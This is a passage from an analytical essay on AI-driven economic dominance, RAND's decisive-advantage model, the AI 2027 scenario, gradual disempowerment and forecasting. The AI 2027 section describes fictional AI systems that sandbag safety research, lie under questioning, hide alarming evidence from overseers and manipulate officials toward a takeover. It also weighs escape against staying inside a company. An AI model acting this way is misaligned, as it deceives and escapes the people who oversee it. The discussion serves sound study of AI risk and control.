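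Most of the gap in the table opens in the last two years before year 20, when the equation makes the leader infinitely large. Ord's work on generation times is a reason to doubt that real growth would follow this curve to the end. If no economy could grow faster than 50 per cent a year, the leader would reach that rate in year 18 and the follower in year 23, after which the leader would stay about 12 times as large. If both economies eventually stopped growing at the same size, the follower would catch up five years after the leader stopped.

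Davidson thinks this limits how long economic dominance would last, but that a leader could get around the limit by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90 per cent of the world's output when it became possible to collect the rest of that energy might take at least 90 per cent of it and keep its lead permanently. He leaves open whether a country's share of the energy could be much larger than its share of the economy, which would depend on how much the first to arrive could claim.

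### Trade and missing supplies

Countries that trade freely grow together, so relative growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone had AGI and the countries producing the other three-quarters traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

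Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 per cent. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 73 per cent, and the same rise would give China two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at 8 per cent, so it is weak evidence about whether a country that starts with 25 per cent could pass 50. Davidson's other suggestion doesn't require such a rise, because the United States and its main allies together already produce slightly more than half.

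But no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chip production is spread over many countries and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Davidson accepts that cutting off trade would be expensive, but thinks a country would soon make up the loss if its economy doubled every year, or even every week. It could also reduce its dependence on others gradually, or negotiate better terms by threatening to cut them off.

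In his example, he assumes that a sudden break would reduce everyone's output to a third, which leaves each country's share unchanged. But the damage could easily be uneven. If the leader had 60 per cent of world output and its output fell to a third, while everyone else's fell only to a half, the two sides would produce the same amount. Suppliers such as ASML could also refuse to sell cheaply and wait for a second buyer with good AI. A leader that was only a few months ahead might have to give them a large part of its gains.

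### Copying at human speed or at AI speed

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that those who are behind can copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technology that already existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, it published a graph showing that performance rose as the model spent longer on a problem. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

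Ordinary business would spread the technology too. AGI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might show workers in German factories how to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots and the German government could tax them.

To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries. Export controls on AI chips are an early step in that direction.

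Kokotajlo replied that people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If one country had superintelligent AI and developed technology 100 times faster than before, foreign engineers would still need months or years to copy each product, and the product would be obsolete by the time they finished. Once AI systems did the research, few people would know any secrets to leak. Davidson answered that the foreign engineers would have AI as well, which should speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention.

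Faster progress could turn a delay that once hardly mattered into an enormous lead. If copying a technology takes a year, a follower is about 3 per cent behind when technology improves by 3 per cent a year, but when technology doubles every month, the leader's is about 4,000 times as advanced. If AI speeds up copying as much as invention, however, the follower stays about 3 per cent behind. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how good the followers' AI would be.

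So far the followers have had good AI despite much smaller budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If developers with so much less computing power can stay within months of the frontier, they are probably getting much of their progress from other people's work. This supports Davidson for now. But if the lag stays at seven months while progress accelerates, the followers' systems will fall further behind in what they can do.

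A follower might overtake the leader. Whitfill imagines that OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A competitor with access to GPT-8 might then build GPT-9 without having paid for the earlier steps. OpenAI could prevent this by keeping its best model for its own staff and selling a weaker one, though it would lose some income. Keeping the best model secret would also make it harder for outsiders to know how large the lead was.

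### Allies today, rivals tomorrow

Davidson's last objection is that the winners could turn on one another. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a rule against outgrowing others.

He doubts that this fear would protect the rest of the world. People already take such risks, as coup plotters do when they set a precedent that others may use against them. A shared ideology might also hold a bloc together, and a single country's government can stop its regions from breaking away, though only while nobody inside the country captures that government. A small group that controlled the leading country's AI might exclude other citizens as readily as it had excluded foreigners.

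Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it has a monopoly on advanced AI for nine months and starts with a trillion dollars' worth of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about 400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach 512 trillion by the end of the monopoly. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world.

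He therefore thought it unlikely, but became less sceptical when he realised the company might start building with the far better AI available after a software intelligence explosion. A company would also find it easier than a country to avoid sales that helped its rivals. But its government would have strong reasons to intervene.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Davidson's equation assumes that growth accelerates. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) instead asks under what conditions a temporary lead would grow or disappear. In this model, a decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

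The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. The technology gap compares how good their AI is, the deployment gap compares how widely they use it, and the hardware gap compares how many chips, data centres and power supplies they have to run it. Some versions add a gap in ordinary capital. Together these determine the income gap. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio between the leader and the follower, so zero means they are equal. If the income gap doubles, an income ratio of 3 becomes 9, and if it doubles again, the ratio becomes 81.

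In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended. If T is the technology gap and D the deployment gap, they change according to

dT/dt = −aT + bD

dD/dt = cT − dD.

Here a is the speed at which copying closes the technology gap, and d is the speed at which the follower catches up in using AI. Two effects help the leader. Experience from wider use improves its technology (with strength b), and better technology encourages wider use (with strength c). (Sytsma uses Greek letters.) The gaps shrink if a + d is positive and a × d is larger than b × c. Otherwise the lead usually grows.

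Suppose a and d are both 0.2. If b and c are both 0.19, the gaps eventually shrink by about 1 per cent a year. If b and c are both 0.21, they grow by about 1 per cent a year. In the model, a small difference in the feedback can therefore determine whether a lead disappears or becomes self-reinforcing.

Sytsma describes three ways to reach the second regime:

- In an intelligence explosion, a becomes negative, so the technology gap feeds itself.
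- In a development flywheel, copying still works, but learning and wider use reinforce each other faster than the follower can catch up.
- In a hardware loop, the leader spends its extra income on data centres, which let it use and improve its AI more.

A shortage of chips can protect the leader's advantage if only the leader can afford to build more.

### How often the gap reaches a hundredfold

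Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly chosen values. Each of the 4,000 runs covered 20 years. The leader's head start was 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity.

A run counted as a DEA-100 if the lead was self-reinforcing and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within the 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader's must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio in time.

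| Length of head start | DEA-100 with fast investment | DEA-100 with slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The lead disappeared in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, however long the head start lasted, though a longer head start made large gaps more common. In runs where the lead was growing but had not reached a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years, so some growing leads would hardly look like domination within a generation.

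Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap (DEA-100), 1,942, or 96 per cent, included an intelligence explosion. The hardware loop produced another 80, and the development flywheel produced only two because wider use of AI soon ran into a shortage of hardware. The gap took a median of about 10 years to arise with an intelligence explosion, though some runs took only three, and about 14.5 years without one, according to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

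These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The number for feedback within technology was equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, and positive values mean an intelligence explosion, so this range alone would produce one in about 63 per cent of runs. On that basis, roughly 78 per cent of runs with an intelligence explosion reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. If the chance of an intelligence explosion were only one in five, about 20 per cent of all runs would reach that gap, instead of 51 per cent.

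The upper limit of 0.50 is also partly a guess, because it rests on Sytsma's assumptions that half of all software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives copying. Sytsma also assumes that copying gets no easier, relative to the gap, as the gap widens, but acknowledges that if it did get easier, leads that grow forever in the model might instead level off at a very large size.

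### What the follower can still do

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader is five times as rich. One policy, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of data centres. The other, ecosystem containment, keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented by year 20:

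| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

With an intelligence explosion, even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average when it didn't prevent the gap altogether. Denial worked better when the follower began it earlier, and strong denial that began soon enough prevented about a quarter of these gaps.

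Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this better for intelligence explosions than for the slower routes. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points. When denial began at a fivefold gap, strong denial prevented three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial, though this comparison rests on only about 80 runs.

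The model also assumes that the follower can impose these policies. A country with a fifth of its rival's income could restrict the rival's access to chips only if it or a friendly country controlled something the rival could not quickly replace. ASML's machines are an example today, but a leader with much better AI would have strong reason to develop its own.

The report leaves out alliances, third countries and war, and Sytsma stresses that a richer country may not be able to force others to obey. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether a country that developed AGI first could completely dominate the countries it beat. A poor country with nuclear weapons might still be very hard to coerce.

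Sytsma also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want, so the model leaves out loss of control. This is the most important omission for an AI takeover. If the leading country lost control of its AI systems, its economic lead might help those systems take over, so a policy that helped one country win the economic race could also make a takeover easier.

### Which events could tip the balance

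In Sytsma's model, an event can change the regime only by changing the feedback itself, not just the size of the lead. If leads are self-reinforcing, a theft that halves the leader's advantage delays its dominance, but the lead grows back. A law that ends chip exports could change the feedback, as could a decision by leading companies to publish their methods.

The closer the competition is to the threshold, the smaller the change needed to cross it. In the example with a and d at 0.2, lowering b and c from 0.21 to 0.19 is enough to make the lead shrink. If b and c were 0.5, they would have to fall by more than 60 per cent, and few single events could achieve that. Near the threshold, though, the gap changes by only about 1 per cent a year, so people would have decades to undo a bad decision. An event is more likely to be final if it moves the competition well past the threshold, for example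 by starting an intelligence explosion.

Davidson's condition of half the world's output is another threshold. On his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent. If Australia left, the others' share would be 49 per cent, and the rest of the world could in theory outgrow them. In practice the rest of the world would also have to act as one bloc, and the difficulty of doing that matters much more than the loss of Australia's 1.5 per cent.

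Small events can also decide who wins, even when someone is almost certain to win. Suppose the two economies in Davidson's equation start at 1 and 0.99 instead of 1 and 0.8, with k still at 0.05. The leader would be only about ten weeks ahead. If an accident stopped its growth for three months, the follower would take the lead and could eventually pull away. With the original five-year lead, the leader would still be four years and nine months ahead after the same accident.

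## AI 2027 and what written scenarios can show

Models like Davidson's and Sytsma's show how a lead might grow, but they leave out the spies, committees and presidents who would decide what to do with it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) adds these people to a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In one, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030, and in the other, a small American committee controls superintelligent AI that obeys it.

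### The story up to October 2027

Most of the early plot follows from the assumption that OpenBrain trains its models to be good at AI research. The third column shows how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI, not counting gains from buying more chips.

| Date | Event | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 automates much routine coding | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 times |
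| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human; OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies | 4 times |
| August 2027 | DeepCent is two months behind, with a speed-up of 10 times | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 times |

OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its staff can no longer follow the work, so they rely on Agent-3 to supervise Agent-4.

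Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks but rewarded honesty only where someone could check the answer. It therefore treats the company's rules as obstacles and secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety research, which suggests it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover when it has no reason to be thinking about them.

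Neither sign is proof, because the probes often raise false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but DeepCent is only two months behind. In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether OpenBrain should carry on.

### What the vote changes

In one ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down. The evidence, the public anger and the Chinese threat are the same in both endings, but two of the ten members vote differently.

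If the committee continues, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The isolated copies tell contradictory lies when questioned, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in readable English. It speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, but people can see when it is plotting.

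In the scenario, then, human survival depends on two votes. But co-author Eli Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that humanity needs further luck in the slowdown ending, which makes the vote look less decisive. The researchers have an aligned system by January 2028, three months after the vote. Rival American companies agree to give up their computing power, nobody on the committee seizes control, and China decides not to go to war. The team tried to write a good ending in which alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't come up with one that seemed realistic.

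The other ending also includes a chance to change course after the vote. In November 2027, China's leader offers major concessions in return for a pause, and the American president refuses because his side is winning. The story could have branched there instead. It could also have branched earlier, since AI 2027 says Agent-4's scheming might well have gone unnoticed, in which case there would have been no memo to leak and probably no vote.

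The takeover in the race ending therefore depends on the vote, but survival is far from assured even after a vote to slow down. Lifland is more certain about what follows once everybody defers to misaligned AI systems. He calls that outcome overdetermined, meaning that people would lose control one way or another. He is less sure that they would die, and put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at under 50 per cent.

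### From good advice to control

The race ending also describes in detail how an AI system with no army or legal authority could come to run a country.

| Step | Date | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 wins more autonomy inside OpenBrain | November 2027 | Weeks |
| Most senior officials come to rely on its advice | From December 2027 | A few months |
| The American and Chinese armed forces hand over more decisions to AI | 2028 | Months |
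| Special economic zones produce a million robots a month | End of 2028 | Under a year |
| The two countries' AIs agree on a shared successor, Consensus-1 | 2029 | About a year |
| Consensus-1 releases biological weapons | Mid-2030 | |

Agent-5 first makes sure that the committee supposed to supervise it sees reassuring evidence and nothing alarming. Ministers, generals and members of Congress then begin to use it for hours every day, partly because those who refuse fall behind their colleagues. Agent-5 slants its advice slightly and brokers favours between politicians. In 2028 it warns the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI gives Beijing the same warning about the United States. Each government then lets its AI run weapons programmes and factories, for fear that the other will do so first.

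Lifland thinks a misaligned AI would usually do better to stay inside its company, though many earlier writers expected it to escape. The leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so an escaped copy would soon fall behind the systems still inside, and people might unite against it if they noticed. By staying, it can win over the company and then the government, much as Pizarro gained more from Atahualpa's authority than from his own 168 men. But the officials in the story fear that a rogue AI might flee to a foreign enemy, as Cortés fled to Tlaxcala.

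*AI 2027* places the point of no return at the end of 2027, about two and a half years before anyone dies. Agent-5 could attempt a coup that December, but people could probably still switch it off. It waits because it loses little by delaying and wants an economy that can run without humans. Lifland admitted that the team had not thought much about exactly how long it would wait.

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. That is hard to believe of the whole sequence, since lobbyists have never persuaded two rival governments to hand over their armed forces. But the story does depend less on Agent-5's persuasiveness than on the generals' fear of China, which is the main reason they give way. A believable agreement between the United States and China in early 2028 would therefore remove much of the pressure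 on them, even if Agent-5 were very persuasive.

### The case that adoption is slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known argument against this timetable, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as the scenario. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and reorganising work around those products. The last stage has usually taken decades. For example, factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, about forty years after the first power stations.

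Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because regulators and managers will demand evidence that it is safe. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a very capable system can do only what people allow it to do, and that organisations already know how to limit permissions, audit decisions and install automatic cut-offs. They expect this kind of supervision to make up more and more of human work.

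Their argument most weakens the middle of the scenario. OpenBrain can deploy its own software overnight, but an army has to buy, test and learn to use a system, and AI 2027 allows only months for this. In the scenario, the Department of Defense signs contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy slows the AI's integration. About a year later, fear of China has overcome that bureaucracy.

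Robot production is easier to check. AI 2027 compares it with the Second World War, when American car makers switched to aircraft and tanks, and assumes that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times as fast. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run took roughly three years from the start of construction to reach a bomber an hour, so at that speed it would take about seven months. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain converts a tenth of America's car factories. All of America's car factories together build about a million cars a month, so AI 2027 estimates that a tenth of them could make 100,000 robots.

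The later growth looks less consistent. AI 2027 says its story speeds up economic growth by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly 30 times, so an economy that now doubles every 20 years would double about every seven and a half months. If robot production grew at that rate from a million a month at the end of 2028, it would add about 46 million robots by the middle of 2030. That would be an enormous workforce, but it seems too small for a robot economy that has filled large parts of the ocean by then. The last year of the story needs much faster growth, which AI 2027 describes as possible but very hard to predict.

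Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in July 2025 in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He pointed out that doctors and other professionals had started using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise. AI can also help with its own adoption. In the scenario, it tells each factory worker which part to install, through a phone or glasses, so nobody has to be retrained first.

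This reply is convincing for advice but less so for machinery. An official can already ask a chatbot about a speech without involving a procurement office. A new robot still has to work outdoors for months before anyone learns how it breaks. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that their robots need real-world testing, but think good simulations would reduce how much they need.

The two sides later found that they disagreed less than their titles suggest. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article from November 2025, they agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built strong AGI, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that AI systems should not control critical systems or make important decisions. They still disagree mostly about whether strong AGI could arrive soon and whether institutions would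 keep to that rule under pressure.

### How the dated predictions have fared

Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that has checked the scenario against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The figure depends on how one combines the results, and a simple average over all the individual predictions gives 75 per cent. By mid-2026 AI Futures Project had raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The two reviews contain clear hits and misses:

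| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI, in October 2025 |
| Other companies 3 to 9 months behind the leader | Top American companies 0 to 2 months apart |
| China about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
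| China begins to merge its AI companies' research in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

In the scenario, AI also makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's study of Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speed-up by October, close to a figure that had looked well out of reach in February. But the two numbers measure different things, and METR's covers only one company.

AI 2027's most important mistake may be overestimating the gap between American companies. The plot relies on a single leading company whose committee can decide for everyone. If three companies were within two months of each other, a vote to slow down at one of them would let another take the lead, unless the government stopped them all. Lifland thinks a small gap could widen during a fast takeoff, because the company with the best AI would get more out of every chip and might buy chips from its rivals. Even so,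 a vote in one company would probably matter less than it does in the story.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have also changed their forecasts. By the time *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had already slipped to 2028, although 2027 was still close to the team's most likely single year. Both later moved their dates back. Then, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) brought his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI counts as an automated coder when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. They gave faster progress on coding tasks as the main reason, and noted that Anthropic's coding tool was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. That revenue is a strong sign of quick adoption in software, but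 it is little evidence of how quickly armies and factories would adopt AI.

The mid-2026 update estimated the automated-coder date in three ways: from the length of tasks AI can complete, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. The three estimates were similar. The authors found this encouraging, but they chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also said that their dates now assume progress as fast as is technically possible. A government that slowed AI down would therefore not prove the forecasts wrong, but the forecasts don't include the probability of that happening.

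None of these results tests the second half of the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026, where they could extend existing trends. They thought progress from automated coding to superhuman AI could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in the story. Being right about revenue in 2025 is a reason to take their judgement of near-term AI progress seriously, but it is hardly evidence about how a committee would respond to an ambiguous memo.

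### Losing influence without a decisive event

People might lose control without any vote, theft or betrayal. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on humans. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to spread ideas. If AI can replace people in all these roles, states and companies will lose little by ignoring what people want.

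Competition drives the process. A company that keeps people in jobs AI could do more cheaply loses business, and a government that insists on human decisions falls behind one that doesn't. Different parts of society also affect each other. Companies run largely by AI would have money to influence politics, and governments that no longer depended on income tax would have less reason to protect workers. Each step might seem sensible and even popular. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose influence this way, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

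In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the committee's vote prevents a takeover by Agent-4 but does not restore ordinary people's bargaining power. By 2029, almost all government revenue is on course to come from AI companies, while most people live on a basic income or work in makeshift government jobs. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to a poor country with giant oil fields.

Gradual disempowerment would be robust, meaning that hardly any single event would stop it. For example, it would continue even if one bank kept its human managers. But it is not inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting how much power AI systems hold and strengthening democratic institutions. People have restrained competition before, as when many countries banned child labour even though it was cheap. Norway stayed a democracy after finding oil in 1969, probably because its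 institutions were already strong.

But people won those earlier fights while they were still needed. Workers could strike, and Norway's government still depended on its citizens' work and taxes. Laws that protect human influence would therefore be easier to pass before AI replaces most workers. AI systems could help by warning people early and making agreements easier to monitor, but an AI that faithfully served a company would also help it win exemptions.

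Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, described a more optimistic argument from an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, which relies on the AI systems' own interests. Assadi argued that many AI systems with different goals would need something like property rights to trade with each other. If they robbed humans because humans had become obsolete, they would set a precedent that better AI systems could later use against them. Lifland objected that this protection lasts only while every system expects a more capable successor, and intelligence presumably has limits. Filan answered that reaching those limits might take ages. Even if Assadi is right, property rights would do less for people whose only asset was a job than for people who own something.

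### What a branch can and cannot show

Scenario analysis works out several detailed futures to see what a plan would have to cope with. *AI 2027* was written by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, and many drafts were thrown away. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* began with a more systematic framework. Its five scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research leads to rapid progress and whether one dominant actor or many competitors control advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. The researchers assessed their drafts internally and asked outside experts for structured feedback.

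In one of the five, Plateau, AI developers run short of good training data, and firms need years to customise AI, check its security and train their staff. In early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. If the run disappoints, AI shares crash, but cheap and useful tools keep spreading. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, and by December a group has removed its safeguards. Criminals then use it to attack small companies and local governments.

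Unlike the split in *AI 2027*, this one depends on something nobody can choose, which is whether the training run works. A policymaker can only prepare for both results. Better cybersecurity would help in either ending, while a ban on releasing powerful models would matter a great deal in one and very little in the other. A story that splits on a decision, as *AI 2027* does, suggests where somebody could intervene.

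Writing a branch in detail can also expose an assumption that a summary would hide. The *AI 2027* team only learned how much the scenario's good outcome depended on solving alignment quickly when they failed to write a version in which it took longer. Readers can do the same kind of check, for example with the robot numbers.

The number of endings in a scenario does not show how likely each one is. AI 2027 has two endings, but its authors thought the race ending was more likely. They added the other partly to explore what success would look like and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem overconfident. The ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations do not each have a 10 per cent chance either.

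Detail makes a scenario feel more real, but it also makes the scenario less likely to happen exactly as written. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Lifland recalled that the team had given a probability of only perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the kind of goal they assigned to their AI systems. Takeover could still be likely, because AI systems with other goals might take over by other routes. To estimate the chance of a takeover, one would have to add up the chances of all those routes, including the ones nobody has written down.

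Choosing the most likely event at every step creates the opposite problem. Lifland gave the example of a wild event with a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 per cent. He thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few such surprises. Its calmest months may therefore be less realistic than its strangest ones, even though critics find the strange ones easier to attack.

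## How much single events matter, and how to put that into a forecast

*AI 2027* has an ending for each result of the committee's vote, but in real history people see only one. To measure how much an event matters, we compare the chance of the outcome if the event happens with the chance if it doesn't. If a takeover would be 30 per cent likely after one result of the vote and 10 per cent likely after the other, the result changes the probability by 20 percentage points. Historians usually have to guess one of the two probabilities, but two economists estimated the difference from data for one kind of event.

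### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, compared what happened in countries after assassins killed the national leader with what happened after they tried and failed. They searched the archives of three American newspapers and found 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, leaving out coups and plots that came to light before anyone acted. Their main comparison uses the 251 attempts in which the attacker used the weapon, for example by firing a gun. The leader died in 59 of them.

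Countries where an attacker tried to kill the leader and failed can serve as a control group for countries where the leader died, like the patients who get a placebo in a drug trial. This works because luck largely decides whether the leader dies once an attacker has fired. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off that would probably have killed him, because bad weather had stopped him from flying and he had to catch a train. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, and killed several bystanders. Simply comparing countries with and without assassinations would be misleading, because people try to kill leaders more often in troubled times. Attempts were more than twice as common during wars.

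Jones and Olken checked whether the two groups of countries were alike before the attacks. They compared eight characteristics, including democracy, war and the leader's age, and only population differed noticeably. If the eight comparisons were independent, at least one difference that large would turn up by chance about a third of the time. They also allowed for the type of weapon, since the leader died in 31 per cent of the attempts with guns but only 7 per cent of those with explosives.

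| Outcome | Difference when the leader died, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Move from autocracy to democracy one year later | +13 |
| Move from autocracy to democracy ten years later | +19 |
| Move from autocracy to democracy twenty years later | +2 |
| Net move towards democracy in countries that were already democratic | −1 |
| Continuation of a war with over 1,000 battle deaths | −25 |
| Escalation of a smaller conflict | +33 |
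| Start of a new war | −2 |

The results for autocracies are strong evidence against the view that single events never change a country's course. Whether a bullet hit its target sometimes decided what kind of government a country had ten years later. But a difference of 13 percentage points means that killing an autocrat brought democracy within a year in only about one extra case in eight. The effect seems to be larger when more power rests with one person, as it did with Atahualpa. However, the estimate for democracies is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect there.

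The results for war are weaker. The two large differences come from few cases, and in one of the two statistical tests that Jones and Olken used, luck alone would produce differences at least that large about 13 per cent of the time. The margin of error for new wars runs from roughly −16 to +11 points, so the estimate doesn't show that assassinations never start wars. Jones and Olken note that, taken literally, this estimate suggests the First World War might have begun even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914. But he was an heir rather than a ruler, so his death is not in their data, and an average over more than a century of attacks could not settle such an unusual case anyway.

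The study also covers only one kind of event, and only leaders whom somebody tried to kill. Nobody has a similar control group for stolen AI models or leaked memos.

Its most useful result for forecasters concerns the time before anyone knows whether the assassin will succeed. Jones and Olken also compared both groups with similar years in which nobody attacked the leader. They call these estimates more speculative, because attempts do not happen at random. A successful attack on an autocrat raised the chance of a move to democracy by about 13 points, and a failed one lowered it by about 1. With a success rate of one in four, the average effect of an attempt is

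0.25 × 13 − 0.75 × 1 = 2.5 points.

Someone who knows only that an assassin is about to strike should therefore hardly change their forecast of whether the country will be democratic, even though the attack may decide it. If an outcome depends heavily on an event nobody can predict, the forecast should stay uncertain until the event has happened.

Effects can also fade. The difference in democracy had almost disappeared after twenty years, though lawful changes of leader were still 21 points more common in the second decade. For a takeover, the lasting effects matter most. MacAskill's essay for Forethought recommends a definition of "lock-in" by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the future is locked in at a certain time if people had good reason to be unsure of its long-run outcome until then, and much less reason afterwards. By this definition, a dramatic change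 of ruler may lock in very little.

### Probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent

Without a control group, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found that experts on world politics were more likely to reject the idea that events had nearly gone another way if they were strongly committed to a general theory of history and preferred firm explanations to open questions.

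Their experiments showed that experts' probability judgements were inconsistent. In one, experts judged how likely the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been to end peacefully and how likely it had been to end more violently. The two probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, since the crisis had to end one way or the other, but they often came to more. Experts gave the violent endings a higher total probability when they considered them in detail than when they judged them all together.

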